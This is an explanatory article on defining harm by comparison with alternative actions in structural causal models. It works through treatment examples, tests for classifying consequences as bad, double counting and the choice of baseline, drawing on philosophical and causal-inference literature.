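# Defining harm by comparison with alternative actions in causal models

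## What it means to define harm by comparison

Defining harm by comparison means judging an action against what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The action harmed a person who would otherwise have fared better, and benefited a person who would otherwise have fared worse. Philosophers and legal theorists use this comparison to determine when someone has done harm. Decision theorists, who study rational choice, can also use it to consider an action's harm and benefit separately instead of only the balance of the two.

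*A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) describes a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. The goal earns her a bonus, so she may be better off overall, but she still has a twisted ankle. Philosophers call the injury a pro tanto harm, meaning a harm as far as it goes, and speak of overall harm when the bad outweighs the good. Decision theorists use a number, called utility, to represent how good an outcome is for someone. Suppose the goal raises her utility by 10 and the injury lowers it by 3. The total gain is 7, which is the same as for a painless way of gaining 7, so nobody could tell from the total alone that she was hurt.

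Averages over many people lose the same information, with more serious consequences. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe a disease that kills half of its untreated patients, and two treatments for it. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, so judging by survival alone gives no reason to prefer either. But Treatment 1 kills nobody, while some of the patients killed by Treatment 2 would have survived untreated. Richens and colleagues assert, without offering a survey, that doctors systematically favour Treatment 1. That preference makes sense even if some doctors don't share it, but survival rates alone can't justify it.

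### Writing the situation as a causal model

Working out who would have lived requires a model of what causes what. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and of background factors, which lie outside the model.

Here is a small model that fits Treatment 2. It has three event variables, which record whether some event happens (1) or does not (0): A for the doctor giving the drug, R for a fatal reaction to it, and Y for the patient's survival. There are three background factors. G is whatever leads the doctor to give the drug or withhold it. D is 1 if the disease is mild enough to clear up by itself, which is so for half of the patients. V is 1 if the patient's body cannot tolerate the drug, which is so for a fifth of them, in mild and severe cases alike. The equations are:

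- A = G
- R = A × V
- Y = (1 − R) × max(A, D)

A patient has the reaction if they take the drug and cannot tolerate it. They survive if they do not have the reaction and either take the drug or have the mild form.

A background state assigns a value to each of G, D and V. Because no variable in the model causes itself, directly or through other variables, a background state determines all the remaining values, which can be worked out in the order A, R, Y. It also determines what would happen under the action the doctor did not take. For example, a patient with the mild disease and no tolerance for the drug would live without the drug and die with it, and both facts hold whichever action the doctor chooses.

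A drawing of the model has an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. Here the arrows go from A to R, from R to Y, and directly from A to Y. The drawing contains less information than the equations because an arrow shows that one variable depends on another but not how (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Models*, 2018). For example, the arrows would be the same if R were a healing response that some patients have to the drug.

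The equations are causal because of how interventions change them. An intervention sets a variable to a value by replacing its equation and leaving all the others alone. Giving nobody the drug, written do(A = 0), means replacing A = G with A = 0. The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill on which the knob sets the gas, the gas feeds the flame and the flame cooks the meat. If someone overrides the flame and holds it at low, the meat comes out rare but the gas stays as high as it was, because intervening on a variable can change its effects but not its causes. A randomised trial aims at this kind of intervention by using a coin flip to decide who takes the drug, so that the usual reasons for taking it no longer determine who takes it.

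### Computing what would have happened

A counterfactual outcome is what would have happened in the same background state had the action been different. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, writes it Yₓ(u), the value of Y in background state u when the equation for X is replaced by X = x. If we knew u, we could find this value by solving the modified equations. Usually we know only what we observed, so Pearl uses three steps: inferring what the observations reveal about the background state (abduction), replacing the equation for the action (action), and recomputing the outcome (prediction).

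Suppose a patient took Treatment 2 and died, so A = 1 and Y = 0. Since A = 1, max(A, D) is 1 whatever D is, and only the reaction can have caused the death. So R = 1, which means V = 1. The death gives no information about D, so the probability that the disease was mild is still 0.5. If we set A to 0, there is no reaction without the drug, so R = 0 and the last equation becomes Y = D. The patient would therefore have survived with probability 0.5.

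The death is used as evidence in the first step but is not held fixed after that. Pearl illustrates this with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". In the first sentence, we keep Kennedy's death as a known fact and revise our view of who killed him. Defining harm by comparison requires the reasoning in the second, where we go back to before Oswald's shot, remove it and leave open whether Kennedy dies.

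It also needs more than the average effects of the actions. Treatment 1 calls for a different equation, Y = max(A × C, D), where C is 1 for the 60% of patients on whom the drug works. Run the same steps for a patient who took Treatment 1 and died. The drug cannot have worked and the disease cannot have been mild, so C = 0 and D = 0, and without the drug the patient would have died just the same. Among a hundred patients of each kind, the two models imply:

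| What each patient's background state implies | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survives with or without the drug | 50 | 40 |
| Survives only without the drug | 0 | 10 |
| Survives only with the drug | 30 | 40 |
| Dies with or without the drug | 20 | 10 |

A trial comparing either drug with no treatment would find 80% survival with the drug and 50% without it. These percentages are sums over the rows, and they are the same for both columns. An experimenter could tell the columns apart from outcomes alone only by observing the same patient with and without the drug, which Pearl notes is impossible. Telling them apart therefore requires some knowledge of the mechanism, in this case that Treatment 2 can kill and Treatment 1 cannot.

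### Where expected utility stops

Causal decision theory is the view that a rational agent should choose by what the available actions would bring about. In Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, the rule is to pick the action x with the highest expected utility,

EU(x) = Σ P(Yₓ = y) × U(y),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y, U(y) is the utility of each, and P(Yₓ = y) is the probability that it would come about under do(X = x). The do matters. If one used the ordinary conditional probability of y given x, Pearl warns, patients would stay away from the doctor to lower the chance that they are seriously ill, and people would tamper with barometers to prevent storms.

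With survival worth 1 and death worth 0, both treatments have an expected utility of 0.8 and no treatment has 0.5. These averages don't show the harm Treatment 2 does, and an older formula from the philosopher David Lewis helps explain why. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents it, Lewis summed over "dependency hypotheses", each a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend on the agent's present acts. In a causal model, background states play this role. An action's expected utility is found by multiplying the utility it would lead to in each background state by that state's probability, then adding the results. Expected utility compares actions only after this averaging, whereas measuring harm requires comparing them within each background state and then averaging. When only the averages are compared, the forty patients Treatment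 2 saves offset the ten it kills who would otherwise have lived.

Causal decision theorists never set out to weigh good effects against bad ones, so this is not an error on their part. The encyclopedia credits Brian Hedden, following Christopher Hitchcock, with showing that it is slightly inaccurate to say, as people usually do, that the theory favours options with good effects. It favours options that would have good outcomes, which is enough for ranking options. But anyone who gives a harm more weight than a lost benefit of the same size needs the finer comparison.

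### The counterfactual comparative account and its rivals

On the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms someone if and only if that person would have been better off without it. Philosophers have usually explained "would have been" in terms of possible worlds. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, counts an event as harmful overall if the person is better off in the closest possible world where it does not occur. A causal model uses an altered equation instead of the closest world, so nobody has to judge which worlds most resemble ours. But "without it" is vague, and anyone using the model must replace it with a definite setting of the action variable, which means choosing a baseline when the agent has more than two options.

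Under this account, the doctor's action harmed the patient who died of Treatment 2 if the disease was mild, but not if it was severe, because the patient would then have died anyway. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with the fact that the drug killed the patient. Fixing this requires the notion of an actual cause, an event that made a difference when some other facts are held as they were.

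Philosophers have argued over the account since at least the 1980s. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem, 2012) addresses five serious objections to it, and in the same year Ben Bradley dismissed the notion of harm itself as "a Frankensteinian jumble". The first formal versions in causal models appeared in 2022. Richens and colleagues proposed a definition that spring, and *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposed a rival one that autumn.

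One way to avoid counterfactuals is a temporal account, on which an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than before. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, says that avoiding counterfactuals is perhaps the biggest attraction of this view, but rejects it because of a simple case. A doctor's treatment slows a patient's worsening disease without stopping it. The patient ends up worse off than before the treatment, so on the temporal account the doctor has done harm. Immerman argues that a good baseline should hold outside factors such as the disease constant, which is why medical researchers compare treated patients with untreated ones instead of comparing the same patients before and after. The temporal account also misses some harms. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, imagines someone who stops a surgeon from curing your blindness. That person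 has harmed you even though your sight is no worse than it was before.

Unruh thinks that critics have dismissed the temporal view too quickly. She distinguishes being in a harmed state from being harmed by someone. The declining patient suffers harm because they are losing well-being, but it does not follow that the doctor inflicted it. This distinction may well rescue the temporal view as an account of harmed states, but it leaves the view without an account of what an action does, which is what a decision theorist wants to know.

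Other philosophers drop comparison. On non-comparative accounts, to harm someone is to cause them to be in a state that is bad in itself, such as pain. Seana Shiffrin's version, as Rabenberg reports it in *Harm*, picks out states that clash severely with the person's will. These accounts can explain harms that comparative accounts miss. Someone who has been in pain since birth was never better off, so on the temporal account they have not been harmed. If Al breaks Tim's nose and somebody else would otherwise have broken it, the counterfactual account also implies no harm, even though a broken nose is bad. But non-comparative accounts have trouble with losses that leave no bad state behind. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, point to painless killing, which is normally harmless on this view because being dead is not usually thought to be an intrinsically bad state. Northcott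 borrows another case from Matthew Hanser. Two people have equally dim vision, one because of an accident, the other because a surgeon partly cured their blindness. Most people judge that only the accident victim has suffered a harm, but the state they share cannot explain this difference.

Unruh proposes a hybrid account, on which a person suffers harm if they are badly off or if their well-being is lower than it was. This account handles more of the cases than either condition does alone. But the counterfactual account has an advantage for choosing between actions, regardless of how many cases it handles, because it compares what each option would lead to, and the agent has to choose between those outcomes.

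Defining harm by comparison assumes that there are facts about what would have happened otherwise. Peet and Pitcovski (2022) argue in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* that if physical processes are as chancy as our best physics suggests, then on the standard approach to counterfactuals the value of any event for a person is indeterminate, ranging from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. They think the only way to avoid this is to adopt a theory of counterfactuals that lets us ignore atypical scenarios, which they also consider problematic. According to the abstract of *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), by Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, in most standard cases of harm it is neither true that the victim would have been better off otherwise nor true that they would not have been.

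Building a causal model does not refute this, because whoever writes the model stipulates the facts in dispute. The stipulation seems easier to justify in some cases than in others. In the example above, the probability of 0.5 represents ignorance about whether the patient's disease was mild, which was already settled before the doctor acted. If the outcome had depended on a coin toss that never happened, it would be much less clear that there was a fact about how the coin would have landed.

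### Did it harm, and how much harm to expect

Two questions about harm are easy to confuse. The first is whether a particular action did harm, given its known outcome. The second, asked before anyone acts, is how much harm the agent should expect from an option. Richens and colleagues address both. Beckers and colleagues hold that the yes-or-no question comes first conceptually, because it makes sense to ask how much harm occurred only after establishing whether any did.

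In the causal model of Treatment 2, if a patient has taken the drug and died, the probability that the drug harmed them is 0.5. Before the doctor gives the drug, the probability of such a harm is 0.1, which is the chance of a fatal reaction (0.2) times the chance that the disease is mild (0.5). Richens and colleagues derive the same figure. For Treatment 1, both probabilities are zero.

The answers can also differ. To find negligence, a court must establish that significant harm occurred, and none did if the patient survives Treatment 2. But the doctor who chose it over Treatment 1 took a one-in-ten risk of killing someone who would have recovered, without improving the patient's chance of survival.

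## Sorting an action's consequences into good and bad

To separate the harm an action does from the good it does, a decision theorist first needs a list of its consequences, which a causal model can provide. For a given background state u, the theorist works out the value of every event variable under the action a and again under an alternative a′. The events whose values differ are the consequences of a relative to a′, so an event variable X is on the list if Xₐ(u) ≠ Xₐ′(u). This procedure follows from the definitions of a background state and an intervention, and it presupposes no particular theory of harm.

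The list of consequences varies with the background state. Treatment 2, for example, is a drug that kills patients who cannot tolerate it, and here the alternative is giving nothing. If the disease is mild and the patient tolerates the drug, the list is empty, because the patient has no reaction and survives either way. If the disease is severe and the patient tolerates the drug, the only consequence is survival. If the disease is mild and the patient cannot tolerate the drug, the consequences are the reaction and death. If the disease is severe and the patient cannot tolerate the drug, the only consequence is the reaction, because the patient would have died anyway, which is the usual problem with back-up causes.

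Intervening on an event does not change its causes, so they never count among its consequences. This answers one counterexample that Johansson and Risberg bring against the counterfactual comparative account. Robin is in intense pain, and an essentially omniscient being therefore believes that Robin is in pain. If the being had lacked this belief, Robin would not have been in pain, so the counterfactual account implies that the belief harms Robin. In a causal model, the arrow runs from the pain to the belief. Intervening to remove the belief does not change the pain, so the belief does not harm Robin.

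### Two tests of badness

Some of the changes on the list may be for the worse and others for the better. There are two ways to test them.

For the removal test, we keep the action fixed, set one event to the value it would have had under the alternative action, and recompute everything downstream using the model's equations. If utility rises, the event was bad, and the size of the rise measures how bad it was.

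In the alternative-action test, we override only the action. An event was bad if some available action would have avoided it and led to a better outcome.

Both tests follow from the definitions of intervention and utility. Neither is any author's official account of harm, but both resemble published accounts. The removal test is close to what philosophers call the causal-counterfactual account. As Beckers and colleagues state it, an event harms someone if it causes a state of affairs without which that person would have been better off. The alternative-action test resembles their formal version of the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms someone if any other setting of the action variable would have given that person more utility.

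To see how the tests differ, suppose a patient will die without an operation, and the operation leaves a scar. Utility is 10 × L − 2 × S, where L is 1 if the patient lives and S is 1 if there is a scar. Operating gives a utility of 8, and not operating gives 0. Both the survival and the scar are consequences of operating.

By the removal test, the scar is bad by 2, because removing it while the patient stays alive raises utility from 8 to 10. Survival is good by 10, because removing it while the scar stays lowers utility from 8 to −2. The good minus the bad is 8, which is the difference in utility between operating and not operating. By the alternative-action test, however, the scar is not bad, because the only way to avoid it is not to operate, which leads to a worse outcome.

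Now suppose the hospital can also do a keyhole operation, which saves the patient without leaving a scar.

| Action | Patient lives | Scar | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operation | No | No | 0 |
| Open operation | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| Keyhole operation | Yes | No | 10 |

The keyhole operation would have avoided the scar and led to a better outcome, so the scar from the open operation is now bad by both tests, although nothing about the patient, the scar or the open operation has changed. By the alternative-action test, whether an event is bad depends on what else the agent could have done. That makes sense for someone deciding what to do, since a scar is a reason to choose differently only if it can be avoided. But it is an odd way to describe the patient's condition, which doesn't depend on what equipment the hospital owns.

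Beckers and colleagues find the same dependence in a case of Shiffrin's. Veronica saves Betty from drowning by grabbing her arm, but breaks it. If the model's only options are leaving Betty in the river and a rescue that breaks her arm, the rescue did not harm her. If the model also includes a rescue that leaves the arm intact, Veronica's rescue may have harmed her, depending on how good an outcome she was entitled to. They say reasonable people might disagree about whether such a rescue was possible.

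In another of their examples, an autonomous car injures its driver by steering into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car. The manufacturer considers only two options, steering into the fence and doing nothing, and doing nothing would have injured the driver more severely. The driver adds a third option, an alert that would have let him steer round the obstacle. The analysis shows that they disagree about which actions to consider, but it doesn't settle who is right.

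The same thing can happen to a whole treatment. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, return to Treatment 1, the drug that either cures patients or does nothing. It harms nobody when compared only with no treatment. Once Treatment 2 is also an option, they calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, because 20% die under Treatment 1 and Treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those, if the effects of the two drugs are independent. Whether to include Treatment 2 in the comparison is a question about the choice of baseline.

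### Harm in one respect and harm overall

Philosophers' distinction between pro tanto harm (harm in one respect) and overall harm helps to explain why the tests disagree. The removal test identifies pro tanto harm, so the scar is bad under this test even when the operation was the best available action.

The alternative-action test is in effect a test for overall harm, although it also seems to be about single events. If any event is bad by this test, some available action would have led to a better outcome, so the agent's action was harmful overall compared with that one. Conversely, if some available action would have led to a better outcome, at least one event must differ between the two outcomes, assuming that utility depends only on events in the model. Every event that differs then counts as bad, even if it had nothing to do with the loss.

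This can give absurd results. Suppose the open operation also gives the patient an enjoyable week off work, worth 1, and the keyhole operation does not. The open operation is then worth 9 and the keyhole operation 10. Since the keyhole operation would have avoided the week off and led to a better outcome, the week off counts as bad. One remedy is to call an event bad only if it is bad by both tests. The week off then doesn't count as bad, because removing it would lower utility, but the avoidable scar still does.

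Johansson and Risberg doubt that the counterfactual account can explain what it is to harm someone in one respect. In their example, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. If he hadn't, he would have sprayed both, although he could have left Batman alone. On one definition, an event harms someone in one respect if they would have been better off in some respect without it. Batman would not have been better off in any respect without the spraying, so the Joker did not harm him even in one respect, which they think cannot be right. On another definition, an event harms someone in one respect if it causes a state without which they would have been better off in some respect. The Joker caused Batman to have gas in at least one eye, and Batman would have been better off in some respect without that. This definition gives the right answer, but they regard it as ad hoc for a defender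 of the counterfactual account, because it comes from a different theory.

In a causal model, whether the gas in Batman's first eye is a consequence of the action depends on the alternative. If the alternative is spraying both eyes, the gas is not a consequence, because it is there either way, so there is nothing to remove. If the alternative is leaving Batman alone, the gas is a consequence, and removing it raises his utility. The definition of "in one respect" therefore does not need to change.

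Because the removal test takes the event's new value from the alternative, it also avoids a problem raised by another of their cases. Batman is ill, and a hundred fans are queuing to cure him. The first ninety-nine have identical pills, and the last has one that also tastes of strawberries and would leave him slightly better off. The first fan gives him her pill. If she hadn't, the second fan would have given him an identical one. On the causal-counterfactual account, the first fan seems to harm him, because she causes him to have a moderately high level of well-being, and in the nearest possibility where he does not have that level, he gets the strawberry pill. But his level is the same whether she acts or the second fan does, so it is not a consequence of her action and the removal test does not apply to it.

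### Counting the same loss twice

An action's good and bad consequences often don't add up to the right total, although they did in the original operation example. We can show this by applying the removal test to two simple structures.

The first is a chain, as in the case of the patient with the mild disease who cannot tolerate Treatment 2. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, removing the reaction lets the patient survive and raises utility by 1, and removing the death also raises it by 1. These add up to a harm of 2, although the patient lost only 1. If the modeller adds a variable for the heart stopping between the reaction and the death, the total becomes 3. The amount of harm therefore depends on how many steps the modeller divides the chain into.

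Johansson and Risberg distinguish events that are harmful in themselves, such as intense pain, from events that are harmful because of what they are related to, such as losing a job. Adding the two kinds together counts the same loss twice, once as itself and once through its cause. A stricter removal test avoids this by holding every other event at its actual value. If we remove the reaction but keep the death, utility does not change, so the reaction scores 0 and the death scores 1. The total is now correct, but the reaction no longer counts as bad, even though it killed the patient.

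Holding other events fixed also changes the answer in a case from Richens and colleagues. Bob has one dollar. Alice steals K dollars from him through his credit card, and Eve gives him K dollars out of pity. By the ordinary removal test, the theft was harmless, because without it Eve would have given him nothing and he would still have one dollar. By the stricter test, we remove the theft but keep the gift. Bob would then have 1 + K dollars, so the theft was bad to the extent of K. Richens and colleagues want this answer because one person's kindness should not by default cancel the harm another person did.

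The stricter test does not help when events matter only together. Suppose an agent gives someone two keys, both of which they need to open a safe whose contents are worth 10. Removing either key would keep the safe shut and lower utility by 10, so under both versions of the removal test each key is worth 10 and the pair seems to be worth 20. The opposite error occurs if an agent takes both keys away. Either loss alone is enough to keep the safe shut, so returning just one key would not help. Neither loss therefore counts as bad, even though together they lower utility by 10.

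To get the correct total, we can start from the alternative and switch the events to their actual values one at a time, so that the changes in utility add up to the whole difference. But whichever key we switch first adds 0 and the other adds 10, so each key's share depends on the order. Averaging over the two orders gives each key 5, which seems fair in this example.

How to classify the scar is less clear. The formula 10 × L − 2 × S implies that being dead and scarred is worse than being dead without a scar, but most people would say that a scar matters only to someone who is alive. If so, utility is L × (10 − 2 × S). Operating is still worth 8 and not operating 0. If we switch survival first, it adds 10 and the scar then subtracts 2. If we switch the scar first, utility stays at 0 because the patient is dead, and survival then adds 8. The net benefit is 8 in both cases, but the operation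 does a harm of 2 in the first order and no harm in the second.

### One variable for the whole outcome

Beckers and colleagues avoid these problems by not sorting the parts of an outcome. Their models have a single outcome variable, O, and each of its values describes everything that matters to the person. They assign utility to these values. They allow interventions on the complete outcome but not on its parts because, they say, they do not want to consider how one part of an outcome causally affects another. Setting up the variable this way also prevents double counting.

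In the operation example, O has three values: dead (utility 0), alive with a scar (8) and alive without one (10), so the model doesn't need a utility for being both dead and scarred. Receiving both keys leads to a single outcome, an open safe, with utility 10. A death lowers utility only once, however many steps lead to it.

With outcomes in this form, the alternative-action test compares totals directly. *Quantifying Harm* defines the amount of harm as roughly how far the utility of the actual outcome falls below the best that another action would have produced, ignoring any utility above a default. The default is fixed in advance, for example by custom. Alice owes a restaurant 100 dollars, and the customary tip is 20, but she has only 5 dollars in cash and no way to get more. If she leaves all 5, she does not harm the waiter, because she could not have left more. If she leaves 1 dollar,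 the harm is 0.04, on a scale where 100 dollars is worth 1.

Combining all of an outcome's consequences into a single value hides the bad ones. The open operation has a value of 8, compared with 0 for not operating, so it does no harm by this comparison, and the model does not represent the scar separately. The same problem arose with the footballer's twisted ankle, which was counted only as part of her overall gain.

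Comparing only total utilities also makes some different situations look the same. In a case from Johansson and Risberg, Batman can give Robin a very good set of golf clubs, give him an even better set, or keep both. He gives Robin the very good set, but would otherwise have given him the better one. They judge that this benefits Robin and does not harm him. If the three options are worth 8, 10 and 0 to Robin, the utilities match those of the open operation, the keyhole operation and no operation. But by the removal test, the scar is bad compared with either alternative, while the very good clubs are bad compared with the better set and good compared with no clubs. Beckers and colleagues could still treat the two cases differently by setting a different default utility in each, but the difference would then come from the default, not the causal model.

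Richens and colleagues raise a related objection about Bob's stolen money. Bob finishes with the dollar he started with, so if the default is that he has one dollar, Alice did not harm him. For the definition to give a harm of K, the default would have to be at least 1 + K dollars, so the more Alice stole, the more money Bob could expect to have. They are also unsure how much Beckers and colleagues mean to include in O. They argue that a definition would be severely limited if it did not cover actions with several outcomes, but Beckers and colleagues apply theirs to models with several variables downstream of the action. The natural reading is that O includes only the parts that make up the final outcome, not the events leading up to it.

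A single outcome variable therefore suits the question of whether an action was harmful overall. Finding out what was bad about the action still requires looking at its consequences separately, and their scores may not add up to the overall score.

### Bad states that are not part of the harm

Pitcovski (2022), in *Explaining Harm*, raises a different objection, which is that not every bad state that depends on an event adds to that event's harm. In his example, an army captures Joseph's town and threatens to torture everyone for life unless the people execute someone and leave the body outside the walls by midnight. They draw lots, Joseph loses, and they inject him with a poison that causes him terrible pain and then kills him. The question is how bad his death was for him, not counting the pain before it.

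Suppose the rest of Joseph's normal life is worth 10, the pain −3 and a lifetime of torture −50. His death deprived him of the rest of his life, so its harm should be 10. The counterfactual account compares what happened with the nearest possible world in which Joseph does not die. If someone else loses the lottery in that world, he gets 10 instead of −3, so the harm of his death is 13, which wrongly includes pain that his death did not cause. If he instead survives the poison, the town has no body to show by midnight and the army tortures him along with the others. He then gets −53 instead of −3, so his death seems to have benefited him by 50.

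Intervening on the death gives the world where Joseph survives the poison. The pain is upstream of the death, so it stays the same and doesn't add to the harm. The torture is downstream and would happen if he survived, so his death counts as a benefit under the ordinary removal test. Under the stricter test, we hold the torture at its actual value, which is no torture, and his death has the expected harm of 10.

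That does not fully answer the objection. Pitcovski sets aside theories that give priority to keeping later events as they were, because on such theories hardly any event would have important consequences. A causal model lets us be more selective, holding some later events fixed and letting others vary, but it does not determine which ones to hold fixed. The right choice may also depend on the conversation. Pitcovski accepts that two townspeople who take the poisoning as given might reasonably conclude that it is better for Joseph to die.

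The objection also applies to events that share a cause. Pitcovski imagines a wall that blocks the view from Noah's apartment and casts a shadow in which a tree blossoms. If the nearest world without the blossom also lacks the wall, the counterfactual account implies that the blossom harms Noah. The blossom is not a harm under the removal test, because overriding it leaves the wall standing, but it is a harm under the alternative-action test, because not building the wall would have prevented the blossom and given Noah a better outcome. The blossom is in the same position as the patient's week off.

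Pitcovski proposes counting only what an event explains. An event harms someone if the states that obtain or fail to obtain because of it are, overall, bad for that person. Joseph's death explains why he missed the rest of his life but not why he was in pain, and the blossom does not explain why Noah lost his view. The proposal is hard to turn into a calculation because it relies on our judgment of what explains what, and Pitcovski deliberately leaves open which theory of explanation is correct.

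The explanation-based account also runs into the problem of alternatives. In a case that Pitcovski takes from Carlson and colleagues, the Riddler is about to spray tear gas in Batman's left eye, which would cause 15 units of pain. The Joker can prevent this by telling the Riddler to stop or by spraying Batman's right eye, which would cause 10 units. The Joker sprays Batman, which explains both why Batman suffers 10 units and why he avoids 15. On balance the action seems to be a benefit, although Carlson and colleagues think it is clearly a harm. One could reject their intuition, but Pitcovski also suggests making the explanation contrastive. The Joker then harms Batman by spraying him rather than telling the Riddler to stop, but not by spraying him rather than doing nothing.

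## Choosing the alternative to compare with

A phrase such as "rather than doing nothing" specifies the alternative to compare with. Most statements about harm contain no such phrase, so anyone calculating harm has to choose a baseline, meaning the action, policy or level of utility to compare the actual outcome with. Whether the outcome counts as a benefit or a harm can depend on this choice.

Suppose Bob is short of money and his neighbour Alice has four options. His utility is −3 if she steals from him, 0 if she does nothing, 5 if she lends him money and 10 if she gives him money. Nothing depends on chance, so we need only one background state. The table shows what five kinds of baseline imply about each action. Duty or custom fixes the default action in advance, and here we assume that Alice has promised Bob a loan. For the default level of utility, we assume that Bob can reasonably expect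 2, which none of her actions would give him exactly.

| Baseline | Steals (−3) | Does nothing (0) | Lends (5) | Gives (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing (0) | Harm of 3 | Neither | Benefit of 5 | Benefit of 10 |
| Default action: the promised loan (5) | Harm of 8 | Harm of 5 | Neither | Benefit of 5 |
| Best alternative: giving (10) | Harm of 13 | Harm of 10 | Harm of 5 | Neither |
| Any better alternative | Harm of 3, 8 or 13 | Harm of 5 or 10 | Harm of 5 | No harm |
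| Default level of utility (2) | Harm of 5 | Harm of 2 | Benefit of 3 | Benefit of 8 |

Lending benefits Bob by 5 compared with doing nothing but harms him by 5 compared with the best alternative. All five baselines imply that stealing harms him and that giving does not, but they differ on doing nothing and lending.

Philosophers usually read the counterfactual comparative account in another way, taking the baseline to be whatever the agent would otherwise have done. Immerman rejects this baseline because of Alastair Norcross's case in which Bobby Knight, furious with a philosopher named Phil, chokes him. Knight has learned to control his anger, and without that training he would have dismembered Phil. Phil is better off choked than dismembered, so on the usual reading Knight did not harm him. Likewise, if Alice would otherwise have robbed Bob, her doing nothing counts as a benefit of 3.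 Immerman concludes that a baseline should be neutral, meaning at least that it should replace the act with one that neither helps nor harms.

Some philosophers still prefer to compare a person's condition with what it was before. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, holds that an event harms someone if it causes them to be worse off than they were. On this view, a treatment that slows a patient's decline does no harm, because it does not cause the decline. Immerman objects to such views with a case in which someone pushes you out of the path of a car and you skin your knee. The push causes you to be worse off than before, but it also saves your life. However, this objection concerns overall harm. Zhou's account is about harm in one respect, and the skinned knee does seem to be a harm in that sense. A decision theorist can adopt the idea by using the person's earlier condition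 as a default level of utility.

### Doing nothing

Immerman proposes that someone harms you if they leave you worse off than you would have been if they had done nothing to you. Knight therefore harmed Phil, regardless of what Knight would have done instead, because Phil would have been fine if Knight had left him alone.

Doing nothing is hard to define. Immerman notes that breathing in a shared room uses up a little of everyone's oxygen, so hardly anyone does strictly nothing to other people. "Nothing" could mean virtually nothing or whatever neither harms nor benefits, and Immerman doesn't choose between the two. The second definition can't be used to calculate harm, because we would already need to know what harm is. In a causal model, one value of the action variable can stand for doing nothing, but the modeller still has to decide what that value covers. For a driver on a motorway,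 it could mean holding the wheel still or letting go of it.

This baseline also implies that neglect harms nobody. If you are looking after your niece at the beach and ignore her while she drowns, you have not harmed her. Immerman accepts this and argues that neglect can be very wrong without being a harm, and that drowning her yourself would have been even worse.

Beckers and colleagues raise a medical version of the problem, in which Treatment 2 saves four patients for each one it kills who would have lived. If the baseline is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, so it seems preferable to one that gives Treatment 2. This follows only if the hospital minimises harm and ignores benefit. A hospital that weighs both would give Treatment 2 unless it counted each death the treatment caused as more than four times as important as a life saved.

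### The golf clubs Alice keeps

The omission problem is that comparative accounts seem to count failures to help as harms. Ben Bradley raised it with a case that Richens and colleagues model a version of. Alice could give Bob a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. In the model, the action A is 1 if she gives him the clubs, the outcome Y is 1 if he has them, and Y = A. If the clubs are worth 1 to Bob, setting A to 1 raises his utility from 0 to 1. If the baseline is the best alternative, or any alternative better for Bob than what Alice did, she has harmed him, though intuitively she has only failed to benefit him.

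Now suppose Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs. If she keeps them, she does harm him. But the variables, the equation and the utilities are the same as before, so no calculation that uses only these can give different answers in the two cases. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tipping. A customer who leaves no tip seems to harm the waiter in the United States, where a waiter's income depends on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip.

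Richens and colleagues reply that a question about harm has to specify a causal model, a utility function and a default action or policy, and may also restrict which causal routes count. If the default is that Alice keeps her clubs, keeping them does no harm, but if the default is that the clerk hands over what Bob paid for, keeping them is a harm of 1. They compare this with measuring a treatment's effectiveness, which also makes sense only relative to a specified alternative.

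On this view, the same death can count as a harm under one choice of default action and not under another. Suppose a patient with the disease from the earlier examples receives no treatment and dies. The disease must have been severe, since mild cases clear up by themselves. If clinical guidelines required the doctor to give Treatment 1, which works on 60% of patients, the probability that the doctor's inaction harmed the patient is 0.6. If the only person present was a passer-by with no duty of care, the default is not to treat, and the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues add that the passer-by may still have acted reprehensibly.

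Beckers and colleagues object that the default action can then never do harm. Suppose a doctor prescribes the recommended medicine and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, but if the recommended medicine is the default, the action is compared with itself and the calculated harm is zero. Richens and colleagues answer that an action is trivially harmless compared with itself, and that someone who asks whether the medicine hurt the patient wants a comparison with no treatment. This is a fair defence, but it means that people must already know which comparison to ask for to get the right answer from the definition.

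### A default level of utility

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility instead, and an action that leaves someone at or above it does no harm. In their version of the golf case, Batman keeps clubs that he might have given to Robin. If the default is Robin's utility without the clubs, Batman does not harm him. But if Batman is a professional golfer who has bought clubs for Robin, his caddy, at the start of every season, the default is Robin's utility with new clubs, and Batman harms him by keeping them.

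A default level has the advantage that it doesn't make any action harmless by definition, so the doctor whose patient had the allergic reaction did harm. The default can also be a range. If guests at a child's birthday party normally bring a present costing between $15 and $20, a cheaper one harms the child, a more expensive one benefits the child, and anything in between does neither.

The choice of default level can change which action has less expected harm, even when the patient's prospects under each action stay the same. In another of their examples, medication keeps a patient stable (worth 0.5), while surgery has a 90% chance of curing the patient (worth 1) and a 10% chance of killing them (worth 0). If the default is full health, medication does a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of 0.1. If the patient has grown used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication does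 no harm and surgery an expected harm of 0.05, so medication becomes the less harmful option.

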